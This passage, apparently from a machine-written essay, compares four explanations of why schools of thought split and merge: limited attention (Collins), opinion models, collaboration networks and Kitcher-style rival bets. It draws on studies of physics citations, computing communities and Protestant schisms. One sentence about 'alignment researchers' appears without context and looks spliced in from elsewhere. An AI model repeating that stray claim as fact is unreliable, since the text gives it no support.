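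This rule doesn't limit the size or number of disciplines. A network with ten times as many authors, and ties in the same proportions, would have the same modularity. Growth still tends to cause splits, because authors can't keep up with everybody. Six people make 15 possible pairs, and sixty people make 1,770. Since new papers mostly follow old ties, a large discipline is likely to contain clusters that seldom work together. The rule doesn't depend on doctrine, so two groups that wrote many papers together would count as one discipline even if they disagreed about everything.

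No available dataset recorded authors, papers and disciplines together, so Sun and colleagues used three datasets that each recorded two of the three. NanoBank lists articles on nanotechnology from 1970 to 2004. Scholarometer users label authors with disciplines. Users of Bibsonomy, a bookmark-sharing service, tag papers. The researchers tuned the model's settings to each dataset and compared the distributions of six quantities. The averages were as follows.

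| Average number of | Dataset | In the data | In the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | NanoBank | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Papers per author | NanoBank | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Authors per discipline | Scholarometer | 45 | 60 |
| Disciplines per author | Scholarometer | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Papers per discipline | Bibsonomy | 24 | 22 |
| Disciplines per paper | Bibsonomy | 3.6 | 3.3 |

The model fits worst on disciplines per author, where its average is more than 50% higher than the real one. The cause is probably the rule that a single paper is enough to make an author a member of a discipline. Sun and colleagues say that requiring more than one paper could correct this, though it would add another setting to tune. The model also overestimates authors per discipline, partly because every extra membership raises both averages.

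The good fits are less impressive than they look. One of the tuned settings controls the number of authors per paper, so a match there was to be expected. More interestingly, the model produces a few huge disciplines and many small ones, as in the data, though no single rule builds that in. But the "disciplines" in Bibsonomy are some 44,000 tags, far more than anyone would count as disciplines or schools. To match the datasets, Sun and colleagues also had to run the tests for splits and mergers at half of all steps for Bibsonomy and at 1 percent of them for Scholarometer. They compared the distribution of each quantity as well as its average, but did not check whether particular disciplines split or merged when the model would have predicted it. They regard the fit as strong support for the role of social ties. It shows that social ties alone could produce the pattern, but other causes could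 too.

### What the links between physics papers predict

Year-to-year changes in physics provide a closer test of the idea that groups merge when ties between them grow. In *Knowledge Evolution in Physics Research*, Liu, Nanetti and Cheong (2018) linked papers published in the American Physical Society's journals in the same year if they cited the same earlier work. They sorted the papers into topical clusters with a program that searches for high modularity, then traced each cluster into the next year through the references that the two years shared.

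They divided the strength of the links between each pair of clusters by the product of the clusters' sizes, then compared the result with how far the pair flowed into the same clusters a year later. Among clusters of at least 100 papers in the 1990s, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.80, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. The ordinary correlation was only 0.50, because merging did not rise in proportion to the links. Strong mergers were rare, and most clusters exchanged only a small part of their references with others.

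Liu and colleagues concluded that they could predict mergers reliably but not splits. They expected a cluster to divide if it already contained clearly separate parts, so they measured how blurred the boundaries between its parts were. Among the tenth of clusters that divided most strongly, an increase of one standard deviation in blurring was associated with a drop of about 0.05 on a splitting scale from 0 to 1. Among the tenth that divided least, blurring made no clear difference. A second measure of internal structure gave nearly the same result.

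The correlation shows that clusters approach each other gradually before they merge, but not why physicists began reading each other's sources, so it supports only half of the collaboration model. Even that support is partly a result of the method. The same kind of program sorts the papers every year, so if physicists' reading habits change slowly, two clusters with strong links this year are likely to be sorted into one next year.

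One of the mergers did not last long. In 1993, papers in a cluster on quantum information and trapped atoms cited many papers on quantum optics, and in 1994 the quantum optics papers cited that cluster in return. The two clusters merged in 1995, the year physicists first turned a dilute gas into a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state in which very cold atoms behave as one. After 1996 the combined cluster split, and one of the resulting clusters was devoted entirely to condensates. Physicists had come together around a set of problems and moved apart within a few years, which is much too short a time for a school to merge or split.

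Liu, Saganowski and colleagues (2018), in *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Evolution of Physics Research*, extended the period to 1981–2010 and trained programs to predict what would happen to each cluster. In the network of papers linked by shared references, they identified 56 mergers and 33 splits among 479 events, most of which were continuations of existing clusters. In a second network, which linked older papers that new papers cited together, they found 46 mergers and 22 splits. The best program for the first network mistook 31 of the 33 splits and 38 of the 56 mergers for continuations. When they used equal numbers of each kind of event, a different program did best. It recognised the rarer kinds much better, but got 62 percent of all events right, against 81 percent before. Splits are hard to foresee partly because they are rare, and using equal numbers removes that difficulty.

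They also looked for early warnings in *betweenness*, the share of the shortest paths through a network that pass through a given paper. Before one merger, 164 of the 1,849 papers in the larger cluster shared references with the smaller one, and their median betweenness was nearly three times that of the whole cluster. Betweenness was low in parts of clusters that were about to break away. This detailed analysis covers only five events, all between 1999 and 2000. In one of them, a cluster of 319 papers had the warning sign of a split but stayed whole, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a cluster may also have to be large before it can split. That would agree with the model of Mäs and colleagues, but it is a guess from a single cluster.

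All this evidence relies on citations, which show attention but not agreement. Collins finds that the fiercest rivals share teachers and topics, so they probably cite much of the same work, and a program would put them in the same cluster. Carnap's and Heidegger's followers might have formed two clusters because they read different work, but two schools that disagree about the same texts could appear as one cluster. Splits and mergers of topical clusters are therefore only indirect evidence about schools.

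### Two computing fields and the Protestant churches

*Life-Cycles and Mutual Effects of Scientific Communities* (Belák, Karnstedt and Hayes, 2010) comes closer to studying schools of thought because its clusters consist of people. It examines two computing fields with related goals and different cultures. Information retrieval is the established research behind search engines, and the semantic web is a younger movement to publish data in forms that machines can interpret. For conference papers from 2000 to 2009, the researchers linked authors whose work later papers cited together. The resulting data covered 5,772 authors in overlapping three-year periods.

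Belák and colleagues found only one merger. A small group interested in search systems dissolved into a group working on question answering, and 11 authors made the move. Both groups belonged to information retrieval, so nothing merged across the two fields. Most often, a large community shrank as it produced several new ones with somewhat different topics. Some of the most distinctive new communities disappeared in the next period. One community, on personal computing tools for the semantic web, was loose when it began in 2003 and much more coherent in 2005. A large European Union project on the same subject started in 2006, and they doubt that this was a coincidence.

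The contrast with physics, where mergers outnumbered splits, may come more from the studies' definitions than from differences between the fields. Belák and colleagues counted a merger only when the share of a group's members who moved, multiplied by the difference in topic, exceeded one half. They admit that this misses cases in which only part of a group joins another. In the second physics study, clusters in successive years could count as related if they overlapped by as little as 30 percent in one network and 10 percent in the other. Whether a field appears to be consolidating or breaking up can depend on where the researcher sets such a threshold.

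Collaboration between the two computing fields did not unite them either. Both fields went on as before, and a community of more than 400 authors developed between them. Most of its members came at first from the semantic web side. In the collaboration model, an author can likewise belong to two disciplines at once, so growing contact between two groups does not have to end in a merger.

Churches leave clearer records than schools of thought, because a denomination has its own organisation and a schism creates a new one. *Explaining schism in American Protestant denominations, 1890-1990* (Sutton and Chaves, 2004) extends earlier statistical work by Robert Liebman, Sutton and Robert Wuthnow with more data and more hypotheses. According to First Things' *Sources of Schism*, a summary of the study, Sutton and Chaves argue that denominations divide in response to leaders who try to consolidate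 the organisation, and not over doctrine alone. Mergers and foundings made schism much more likely, while a past schism made another less likely.

This resembles the cycle in the model of Mäs and colleagues, where a merger creates a group so large that it splits, but the explanation is different. The summary's example is the schism of 1848 among the Plymouth Brethren, a Protestant movement, over who could take communion. Sutton and Chaves connect that dispute to whether a central authority should impose one policy on every congregation. The members who left were resisting control rather than trying to stand out from a crowd. The effect of foundings also points to consolidation rather than size, since a newly founded denomination need not be large. Applied to intellectuals, the finding would suggest that a merger of two schools is most likely to fail when somebody tries to enforce a common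 doctrine, though few schools of philosophy have had anyone with the power to do that.

### What both models leave out

Neither model has succession. The opinion model keeps the same 100 agents throughout, and authors in the collaboration model arrive but never retire. A group can therefore disappear only by joining another or breaking into pieces. It cannot die out, as surplus schools usually do in Collins's account.

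They also have no equivalent of a school's material base. The number of papers in the collaboration model rises steadily, and no discipline loses posts or funding. Mergers there result from frequent collaboration, so the model can't represent two shrinking schools that combine for protection. One could add money to either model, for example by letting newcomers join better-funded groups more often, but as they stand, neither can reproduce the rule that weak schools unite. Agents in these models also gain nothing from having an opponent, because one who differs from the crowd gets no more notice than one who agrees with it.

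Sun and colleagues' model also leaves out discoveries. Coccia (2019), in *How Do Scientific Disciplines Evolve in Applied Sciences?*, attributes the division of experimental physics into new fields to discoveries and new technologies, and thinks that computers also brought its experimental and theoretical branches closer together. A new instrument can give physicists a reason to form a group and write papers together, but a model based on co-authorship would record only the papers. Sun and colleagues accept this limit and offer their model as a purely social baseline, so that later studies can measure how much discoveries add.

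*On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress* describes a model whose agents respond to one another and to a truth they could find, and also make random moves. Randomness has the opposite effect from the one in the model of Mäs and colleagues. More of it left fewer clusters and brought the agents' views closer to the truth, especially when each agent could influence only its near neighbours. Random movement brought together clusters that would otherwise have stayed apart. The two models seem to differ because the randomness in this one does not grow with the number of people who agree. Whether independent-minded scholars split schools or merge them may therefore depend on whether their independence is a reaction to the size of the group.

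## Returns and disagreement: schools as rival bets on a problem

Researchers may also divide for reasons that come from the work itself. Some may think a neglected line of research offers a better chance of discovery, and others may interpret the same evidence differently. On this view, schools are rival bets on how to solve a problem. Philosophers of science have built several models of such bets, none of which limits how many positions an audience can follow.

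### Why some researchers leave the better method

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a single chemist has a better chance with X-rays. In one country every chemist therefore uses X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure, because only model-building could have revealed it. In a neighbouring country the chemists care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a chemist's chance of winning is the chance that the method succeeds, divided by the number of people using it. Kitcher compares choosing a method to buying a ticket in a lottery that may not pay out.

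Suppose there are 100 researchers, and the chances that the two methods succeed when n people work on them are

p₁(n) = 0.6(1 − e^(−0.05n))

p₂(n) = 0.3(1 − e^(−0.05n))

Each additional researcher adds less to a method's chance of success than the one before. That chance never exceeds 60 percent for the first method or 30 percent for the second, however many people join.

If all 100 people use the first method, each has about a 0.6 percent chance of the prize. Anyone who switches to the second method alone has a 1.5 percent chance, so people begin to switch. They stop when 72 use the first method and 28 use the second. At that point, switching would lower anyone's chance, from 0.811 to 0.792 percent for those using the first method and from 0.807 to 0.801 percent for those using the second. They would split this way even if everyone read everything the others wrote, because people who use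 the same method have to share its credit.

| Researchers on the first and second methods | Chance the first succeeds | Chance the second succeeds | Chance either succeeds | Chance of the prize, first method | Chance of the prize, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% | 0.60% | – |
| 72 and 28 | 58.4% | 22.6% | 81.0% | 0.81% | 0.81% |
| 57 and 43 | 56.5% | 26.5% | 83.0% | 0.99% | 0.62% |

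The chance that either method succeeds is the sum of the two separate chances only if at most one of them can work, which Kitcher assumes to keep the algebra simple. The sum is highest when the number of people on the first method is

n = (0.05 × 100 + ln 0.6 − ln 0.3) / (2 × 0.05) ≈ 57

The prize-seekers don't reach this division because they compare their shares of the credit, while the community's chances depend on what each person adds. At 72 and 28, every researcher has about a 0.81 percent chance of winning the prize. But the 72nd person on the first method adds only 0.08 percentage points to its chance of success, since the other 71 would probably have found the answer anyway. The same person would add 0.36 points to the second method's chance. Switching would help the community but slightly reduce that researcher's own chance of the prize, so too many people stay with the better method.

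The loss is small, about two percentage points, and the prize-seekers still do far better than the chemists who all chose X-rays. If both methods could work and their chances of success were independent, the best division would be about 63 and 37, closer to where they settle. Kitcher also gives a shortcut for the settling point, which divides people in proportion to the methods' ceilings and here gives 67 and 33. It is less accurate in this case because it assumes that both methods are near their ceilings, and 28 people bring the second method to only three-quarters of its ceiling.

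Changing how credit is given could close the gap. If the second method's discoverers received about 1.6 times as much credit, researchers would settle into a 57–43 split between the two methods. This fits Kleinberg and Oren's more general claim in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* that a community can be more productive when some questions bring more credit than they deserve. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defends the existing practice of rewarding only the first to make a discovery, which he thinks is especially good at spreading effort among research programmes in a way that benefits society.

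### Pioneers and the size of the field

In this example, the first person to try a method gets the best return. Kitcher thinks this may be unrealistic, because a method may achieve little until enough people are working on it. So he tries a second formula, in which the chance of success rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off as more people join.

Suppose each method needs 25 people to reach its ceiling, and the ceilings are still 60 and 30 percent. A researcher who leaves the other 99 to try the second method has a 0.14 percent chance of the prize, against 0.6 percent for staying. Nobody leaves, although dividing the field would raise its chance of success from 60 to 90 percent. If six people leave together, each has a 0.73 percent chance, and others then have reason to follow until 33 have moved. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can take their students with them make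 a field more flexible. If he is right, new lines of research are more likely to start with an established group than with one researcher working alone. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science, as well as self-interest, affect how researchers spread out.

The number of research programmes in Kitcher's model depends on the size of the field. If we add a third method with a ceiling of 8 percent to the first pair of formulas, a pioneer on it in a field of 100 would have a 0.39 percent chance of the prize, less than half of what the other two methods offer. As the field grows, crowding on those two methods reduces each researcher's share, and at about 230 researchers the third becomes worth trying. Collins would expect a growing field to fill its few slots and then squeeze out newcomers. In Kitcher's model, any new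 method can attract researchers if the return to the first ones is high enough.

Attention and credit are both scarce, but they limit different things. In Collins's account, limited attention restricts how many positions people can follow, whereas in Kitcher's, people using the same method have to share the credit it earns.

Real researchers don't know the formulas. Kitcher replies that they often have a rough sense that a method has too many or too few people, and that his probabilities only make this sense precise. But Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two key assumptions changed the behaviour of both Kitcher's and Strevens's models, according to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a page about Weisberg's research. The numbers 72 and 28 therefore illustrate how sharing credit can spread people across methods, but they don't predict the size of real groups.

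### Betting on a theory without believing it

People who choose different methods need not disagree about anything. In Kitcher's story, every chemist thinks X-rays are more promising, even those who build models. A field can divide its work without any schools, since a school's members share a position and defend it.

Kitcher's model of rival theories is closer to schools than his model of rival methods. He assumes that scientists want later generations to remember them as early supporters of the winning theory. If the evidence makes one theory 55 percent probable and its only rival 45 percent, about 55 of 100 scientists will settle on the first and 45 on the second. This holds as long as both theories have enough people to develop them properly, and the two groups last as long as the evidence is close.

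Kitcher's historical cases show why a stubborn minority can be useful. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could be strong enough to move continents, yet a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Most geologists came to accept in the 1960s that continents move. Joseph Priestley likewise kept defending phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, when almost all other chemists had abandoned it. Kitcher thinks chemistry was no worse off for this, even if Priestley was being unreasonable. But he does not show that du Toit or Priestley chose his theory because few others were working on it. As far as these cases show, each man simply believed his theory. The cases therefore support the value of dividing a field better than they support Kitcher's explanation of how it divides.

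### When specialists stop sharing a vocabulary

Kitcher's chemists can all recognise the right answer when somebody finds it. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn, author of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), came to think that scientists sometimes lose this shared ability. In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) compares the splitting of scientific specialties to one biological species becoming two.

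His argument concerns words for kinds of things, such as "planet" or "gold". Within one vocabulary, two kinds can share members only if one includes the other, as animals include dogs. Ptolemy's followers, who put the earth at the centre of the heavens, counted the sun and moon as planets but not the earth, while Copernicus counted the earth but not the sun or moon. These two kinds of planet overlap, but neither includes the other, so neither side can add the other's "planet" to its own vocabulary without rearranging the words it already has.

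People can still learn both vocabularies, as historians do when they read old texts. Kuhn calls such people bilinguals rather than translators, because some statements in one vocabulary have no exact equivalent in the other. A bilingual must remember which community they are speaking to, because the same sentence may make a different claim in each, and evidence for one claim may not be evidence for the other. Kuhn regards the resulting breakdowns in discussion as the main symptom that a new specialty is forming. Separating lets each group discuss its own problems without constant misunderstanding.

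Kuhn suspected that progress required this loss of contact, though he was reluctant to accept the idea. Specialists isolated from their neighbours can develop finer tools for a narrower set of problems, so the sciences together can solve more problems. The comparison with species also suggests that a separation is hard to recognise until some time after it happens, and that nobody can say exactly when it happened.

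Kuhn's account explains how arguments end better than how they start. Two schools need enough shared vocabulary to know what they disagree about, and specialties that have fully separated no longer have much to argue over. His account fits a school that becomes a separate discipline better than one that splits into rivals within a field. The 1990 essay is a brief sketch of a book he was still writing, and it supports the claim with examples instead of a survey of specialties. Vocabularies may well drift apart because two groups have stopped working together for other reasons.

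### When researchers distrust each other's evidence

A shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) used a model to show that a group of truth-seekers can divide permanently over a single question if they discount evidence from people who disagree with them. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) extended the model to two unrelated questions to find out why people who disagree about one thing tend to disagree about others.

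Each question is a choice between two actions, like doctors choosing between two pills. The old pill works half the time. The new one works a little more often, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new pill is better. In every round, those who think it is better give it to a fixed number of patients and report the results to everyone. Those who prefer the old pill learn nothing new from using it. When all the doctors trust all the reports, they always end up agreeing, usually that the new pill is better but sometimes, mistakenly, that the old one is.

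Weatherall and O'Connor then let trust fall with disagreement. A doctor who hears a report E from a colleague believes it with probability

P′(E) = 1 − d · m · (1 − P(E))

or zero if this would be negative. Here P(E) is how likely the doctor thought that result was beforehand, d is the distance between the two doctors' beliefs, and m is the strength of mistrust. The doctor's new belief in the pill, H, is a weighted average:

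P′(H) = P(H given E) · P′(E) + P(H given not-E) · (1 − P′(E))

When the distance d is 0, the doctor accepts the report completely. When d times m is 1, P′(E) equals P(E), so the report doesn't change the doctor's beliefs. For larger distances, Weatherall and O'Connor tried one rule under which doctors ignore the report and another under which they move away from what it supports.

With two questions, d is the straight-line distance between two people's pairs of beliefs. Suppose m is 1.25, so influence stops at a distance of 0.8. Two doctors who agree on the first question and differ by 0.6 on the second still learn from each other. If they also differ by 0.8 on the first, the distance is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, and neither learns anything from the other about either question.

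Weatherall and O'Connor ran their model 1,024 times for each combination of settings. With little mistrust, the most likely result in a typical setting was agreement on the truth about both questions. With more mistrust, the group often divided over one question, and with a great deal it almost always divided over both. People who disagreed about one question tended to disagree about the other too. The correlation between people's two beliefs was higher at every setting than when people judged trust separately for each question. It weakened at high mistrust because the group broke into four factions, one for each combination of answers.

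More mistrust also left more people with false beliefs. Only people who hold the true view test the better pill, and those with the false view, who most need the evidence, ignore it because they mistrust its source. In divided groups, the share with the false belief rose towards one half as mistrust increased.

The result helps explain why a school's members often share a bundle of logically unconnected views. The number of possible factions depends on the number of open questions (two for one question, four for two, eight for three), not on attention. Like the model of Mäs and colleagues, this one has no teachers or pupils, and its factions form among people who start with scattered opinions. A group that agreed on everything could still divide if a new question arose and mistrust were strong enough.

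Weatherall and O'Connor present this as a "how possibly" model, which shows that mistrust alone can produce factions without showing that it produced any real one. Under a different rule, where people trusted anyone who agreed with them on at least one subject, having more subjects in common could bring them together. The model also assumes that all the evidence is honest. When some sources are trying to mislead, mistrusting them can protect a community.

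### How rival bets come together

Researchers who divide because they disagree about the work can reunite when a result ends the disagreement. According to Kitcher, this requires that one theory overcome its known problems while the other fails to overcome its own, despite having enough people working on it to give it a fair chance. A theory that nobody pursued has not lost in this sense, so agreeing too early can leave a dispute unsettled.

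In Kitcher's account, chemists gave up phlogiston in this way. Almost every chemist in Europe accepted the theory in the early 1770s, and by 1804 it was dead. But thirty years is about one generation by Collins's measure, so the two schools may have merged as older chemists changed their minds, or the phlogiston school may have died out because those chemists kept their views while their students learned the new chemistry. The two dates can't show how much of each happened.

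A result can settle a dispute only if both sides believe it. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, when mistrust is low enough, people who disagree completely still influence each other a little, and any division is temporary. Above that level, evidence from the other side may change nothing. But agreement on a side issue can help. If the two doctors whose distance was 1 came to agree on the first question, they would be only 0.6 apart and would begin to learn from each other's evidence on the second. Each would first have to get the answer to the first question from their own work or from someone they already trusted.

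Researchers may also have good reason to doubt a rival's result. Romero (2017) argues that Kitcher and Strevens, in defending scientific credit, assume that findings hold up when others repeat the experiments. He thinks rewarding only the first discoverer discourages people from repeating experiments, which would make it harder for any single result to end a dispute.

A shared tool can make a dispute pointless without showing that either side was wrong. Kitcher's chemists have to choose between photographs and models, but in the real search for the structure of DNA, James Watson and Francis Crick built models and checked them against X-ray evidence that others had collected. Once the same people use both methods, separate groups have little reason to defend them. Coccia suggests that computers may have done something similar for experimental and theoretical physics.

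Some combinations of this kind add a new specialty without merging the old ones. Physical chemistry and molecular biology both arose where two specialties overlapped, and people at the time often welcomed them as reunifying the sciences. Kuhn observes that each became another specialty, with its own journals, societies and university posts, while the older specialties carried on. Collins makes a similar point about biochemistry, which he traces to physicists moving into a neighbouring field.

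A group can also dissolve because its method comes to look less promising. In the first example, suppose new evidence lowers the second method's ceiling from 30 percent while the first method's stays at 60. People start returning to the first method, and once the second method's ceiling falls below about 12 percent, even the last person using it would do better to switch back. In this example the losing group's members join their rivals, whereas in Collins's account a losing school usually disappears because it can't recruit. In practice, many members would have spent too long learning a method to give it up so easily.

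### Stated reasons and career motives

One objection is that people who leave a school will always say they disagreed with it, even if they left because it had too many able people. If Collins is right that pupils break away because they need reputations of their own, the reasons they give may follow from the break instead of causing it.

Collins thinks the sharpest attacks come from intellectuals who are entering mid-career and haven't yet realised that the field has no room for them. They attack in the name of truth, and Collins says such an attacker "should not be convicted of insincerity". Serious intellectuals are trying to contribute to knowledge, and the more committed they are, the harder they find it to separate the merit of their ideas from the recognition they think they deserve.

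This answers the charge of dishonesty but leaves open what caused the break, because a sincere reason can still be the wrong explanation. Career rivalry may explain how heated a quarrel gets better than it explains what the quarrel is about. Collins notes that polemics tend to subside once a pupil has broken away successfully. His example is Friedrich Engels, who in later life generously credited the German Idealists with preparing the way for Marx and himself. Engels had not become an Idealist, and he still disagreed with them when he no longer needed to attack them, which suggests that the disagreement was more than a cover for ambition.

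Kitcher's model weakens the contrast between reasons and careers. His prize-seekers are motivated only by ambition, yet the merits of the two methods determine how many choose each one. A chemist who takes up model-building to win a prize and one who does so because she thinks others have neglected it would both say that the method deserves more work, and with the split at 72 and 28, both would be right. The same may be true of alignment researchers, who also gave technical reasons for parting. So evidence that people gained by leaving a school doesn't refute the reasons they gave. Those reasons look weaker if a later result removes them and the two sides keep quarrelling about something else.

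## What would tell the four explanations apart

A single quarrel is poor evidence of why schools divide, because almost any reason people give for leaving fits all four explanations. A long series of splits and mergers would be better evidence, because the explanations make different predictions about how many schools a field can hold, what happens before a merger, which school splits first and where it divides.

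### Four points of disagreement

Only Collins sets a limit on the number of schools. In the other three accounts, the number can keep rising as a field grows. Fields whose population has grown several times over would give the best evidence. If a field grew tenfold and still had five lasting schools, that would support Collins. If it went from five schools to thirty, that would count heavily against him.

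Unlike the other explanations, Collins's also implies that crowding should cause some mergers, even among schools with secure support. His rule about numbers seems to lead only to extinctions by itself, but according to Lundberg, the 1998 book adds that when a field has more schools than it can sustain, someone usually reduces the number. This may be a sceptic who attacks every position at once, or a thinker who combines several positions into one system.

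In the model of Mäs and colleagues, crowding can also cause mergers, but only when there are many more groups. Six groups spread evenly over the model's 500-point opinion scale would be about 83 points apart, and with the settings described earlier, groups hardly attract each other even when they are ten points apart. In the other two accounts, mergers don't depend on the number of other schools.

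The explanations also differ on which school is most likely to split. For Collins, it is the school whose support is growing. The stability of the Hellenistic schools suggests that growth matters more than wealth. If schools split because people want to stand out, it is the school with the most like-minded members. In the collaboration model, it is the school whose parts have the fewest ties to one another. If schools are bets, it is one with too many people for what its approach can still yield, or one whose members distrust each other's evidence on a new question.

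The explanations also differ on how a school splits. Collins expects the ablest pupils of one famous teacher to end up on different sides, with doctrines that move apart as they compete. If schools are bets, the difference in judgement comes before the split. Dated letters or lecture notes could show whether it did. In the collaboration model, the two sides are people who already published separately, and they need not disagree about anything.

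| | Limited attention | Wish to stand out | Collaboration | Rival bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is there a ceiling on the number of schools?** | Yes, about six in one attention space | No, the number rises with the population | No, it depends on the pattern of ties | No, it depends on how many approaches are worth pursuing |
| **What comes before a merger?** | Too many schools, or a loss of support | Two groups' views drift close together | More joint work between two groups | A result both sides accept, or a shared tool |
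| **Which school splits first?** | The one whose support is growing | The largest | The one with the fewest ties between its parts | The most crowded for what its approach can yield, or the one most divided over a new question |
| **What line does the split follow?** | Career position, as pupils of one teacher compete | Small differences of opinion, widened by chance | Who already works with whom | Judgements about which approach will work |
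| **When do doctrines diverge?** | During the competition and after it | At the moment of the break | Perhaps never | Before the break |

The last three columns show what the models imply for schools of thought. The original papers are about opinions, co-authors and research methods, and do not make these predictions.

The predictions often point to the same school, because large schools tend to be well funded and loosely connected. If such a school splits, that supports three explanations at once. Unusual cases are more informative. Suppose one school has twenty members and a growing number of secure posts, while another has two hundred members, most of them unpaid. Collins would expect the small school to split first if the field has free slots. If schools split because members wish to stand out, the large one should split first. If schools are bets, neither should split unless somebody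 has a promising approach that the others are neglecting.

Rivalry does not help us choose between the explanations. Lundberg objects that Collins's evidence for the law of small numbers is competition among philosophers, which Mannheim's and Bourdieu's theories explain equally well. He adds that Collins inferred the motive behind the competition instead of observing it. Collins calls this motive *emotional energy*, the confidence and drive that people gain from successful encounters with others. He does not study letters, diaries or conferences in the book that might reveal it, although he notes that such material is abundant from the eighteenth century onwards. A historian could use this material to check whether unnoticed thinkers lose heart before their students leave, as Collins's account requires, or only afterwards.

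### What counts as one attention space

Counting schools requires deciding which field they belong to. Collins says that a field can reduce conflict and open up careers by dividing into specialties, each with its own attention space and law of small numbers. Experimental psychology separated in this way from the philosophy departments where it began. But because fields can divide, the law is very hard to refute.

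Suppose each attention space holds three to six schools. Two spaces can then hold six to twelve, and three can hold nine to eighteen. Because these ranges overlap, the law allows any total of three or more. If a historian finds seven schools, a defender of the law can say the field was really two specialties, one with three schools and one with four. If the historian finds only one or two, the defender can say the field was stagnant. No count could contradict the law unless somebody had fixed the boundaries of the field beforehand.

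The boundary of an attention space therefore needs a sign that doesn't depend on the number of schools, and Collins's remarks on trespassers suggest one. When outsiders publish on a specialty's subject, its members tend to find the work uninteresting or out of focus because it ignores the questions they are arguing about. They often blame a lack of training, such as never having worked in the archives or at a laboratory bench. Close rivals, such as the symbolic interactionists and Garfinkel's followers, instead accuse each other of being wrong or unoriginal. Reviewers can be equally hostile in both cases, so the content of their complaints is the better sign. People who call each other wrong, rather than irrelevant, probably share an attention space.

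Hostile reviews survive only from some periods, so a historian may need a cruder boundary, such as the jobs people compete for. The American sociologist Andrew Abbott describes disciplines in the United States as mainly labour markets organised around university departments (*Después de Chaos. Auto similaridad en las ciencias sociales*, 2016). Departments stay in place for generations while the ideas inside them change, so a historian can list a discipline's departments without knowing how many schools it contains. But people can compete for the same posts without reading one another, and this method would not work at all for Hellenistic Athens.

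Intrusions from other disciplines can also test whether there is a ceiling on the number of schools. Collins says that a border crossing upsets the local division of attention. In the late twentieth century, for example, a movement drawing on semiotics, phenomenology and the social sciences entered the study of literature, and evolutionary biology entered psychology. If a field was already full and newcomers take a slot, a local school should lose its place or merge with another. Without a ceiling, the newcomers would add to the total. Collins notes that older lines of work don't automatically disappear after an intrusion, and that their defenders often become more inventive. The test should therefore compare the number of schools before and after the intrusion, without assuming that any particular school will fail.

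### The same opposition at every level

Even with a fixed boundary, the number of schools counted depends on how closely an observer looks. Abbott argues in *Chaos of Disciplines* (2001) that the opposing perspectives in a discipline resemble fractals, shapes whose parts repeat the pattern of the whole. Scholars divide over an opposition, and each side then divides again over the same one.

His favourite example is the dispute in social science between positivists, who measure social life and look for general causes, and interpretivists, who ask what actions mean to the people involved. In sociology, positivists prefer surveys and interpretivists prefer ethnography, which means living among the people they study. These two groups are the first level of the split.

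Abbott (2004), in *Methods of Discovery*, divides each side of the example again. Some survey researchers worry about how people understand the questions, while others trust that misunderstandings will cancel out as random error. Some ethnographers index their field notes and look for patterns in the codes, while others study how people used particular words in particular sentences. So the positivists and the interpretivists each split into a positivist and an interpretive group, and the field now has four groups.

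The 2016 article describes a dispute that could form a third level of division. Social statisticians, who are among the most positivist sociologists, argue about specialised techniques such as fixed-effects models, which compare each person or place with itself at different times. Abbott observes that these arguments are often about what "cause" means, which is a question of interpretation. If we treat the statisticians as the survey researchers who trust random error, that group divides too, and the field has five groups. If all four groups divided in the same way, there would be eight.

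A historian counting groups in the same field at the same time would find two at the first level, below Collins's usual minimum of three. The four groups at the second level would fit his law, and the eight at the third would break it.

Asking scholars which group they belong to doesn't settle the matter, because the labels are relative. Someone ethnographers call a positivist may look like an interpretivist to a statistician. Scholars also choose the level of comparison that suits them. According to Abbott, scholars who want to treat an opponent's view as a variant of their own can trace both to a distant common ancestor, while those who want to seem different can ignore that ancestry and stress a local disagreement.

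Similar methods don't make two groups one school either. Survey researchers who rely on random error have more in common, in some ways, with ethnographers who code their notes than with survey researchers who worry about how people understand the questions. Abbott also describes historians who adopted causal methods and sociologists who turned to narrative. Each group moved closer to the mainstream of the other discipline but remained part of its own.

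If a school must recruit successors, many of these branches don't count as schools. Abbott says that scholars choose between the two sides day by day, and that hardly anyone always chooses the same way. Most of the groups at the second and third levels may therefore be habits of work that people move in and out of, and a historian would have to find out which of them trained their own students.

Abbott's account also predicts where a victorious school will divide. He says the winners of a dispute often take over the losers' subjects and divide along the old line. His example is conflict theory, Collins's own tradition. In the 1970s its supporters defeated the consensus theorists in American sociology, who explained society by shared norms. The conflict theorists then had to defend the reality of stable institutions against economists who explained everything by individual choices, which put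 them in their defeated opponents' position. Collins also expects schools to split after a victory, but along lines set by competition for places. A historian could tell the two accounts apart by checking whether the new quarrel repeats the old one.

Abbott and Collins also disagree about what happens when resources are scarce. Abbott thinks a field is then more likely to repeat its old division, while Collins expects its schools to unite. Abbott thinks a field with plentiful resources can subdivide almost without limit, as biology did into ecology, genetics and other specialties. His account also allows tiny sects to survive at the extremes of a field. If such sects regularly lasted more than two generations alongside six larger schools, Collins's law of small numbers would be wrong, but Abbott doesn't say how long they last.

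### Positions that live or die by their followers

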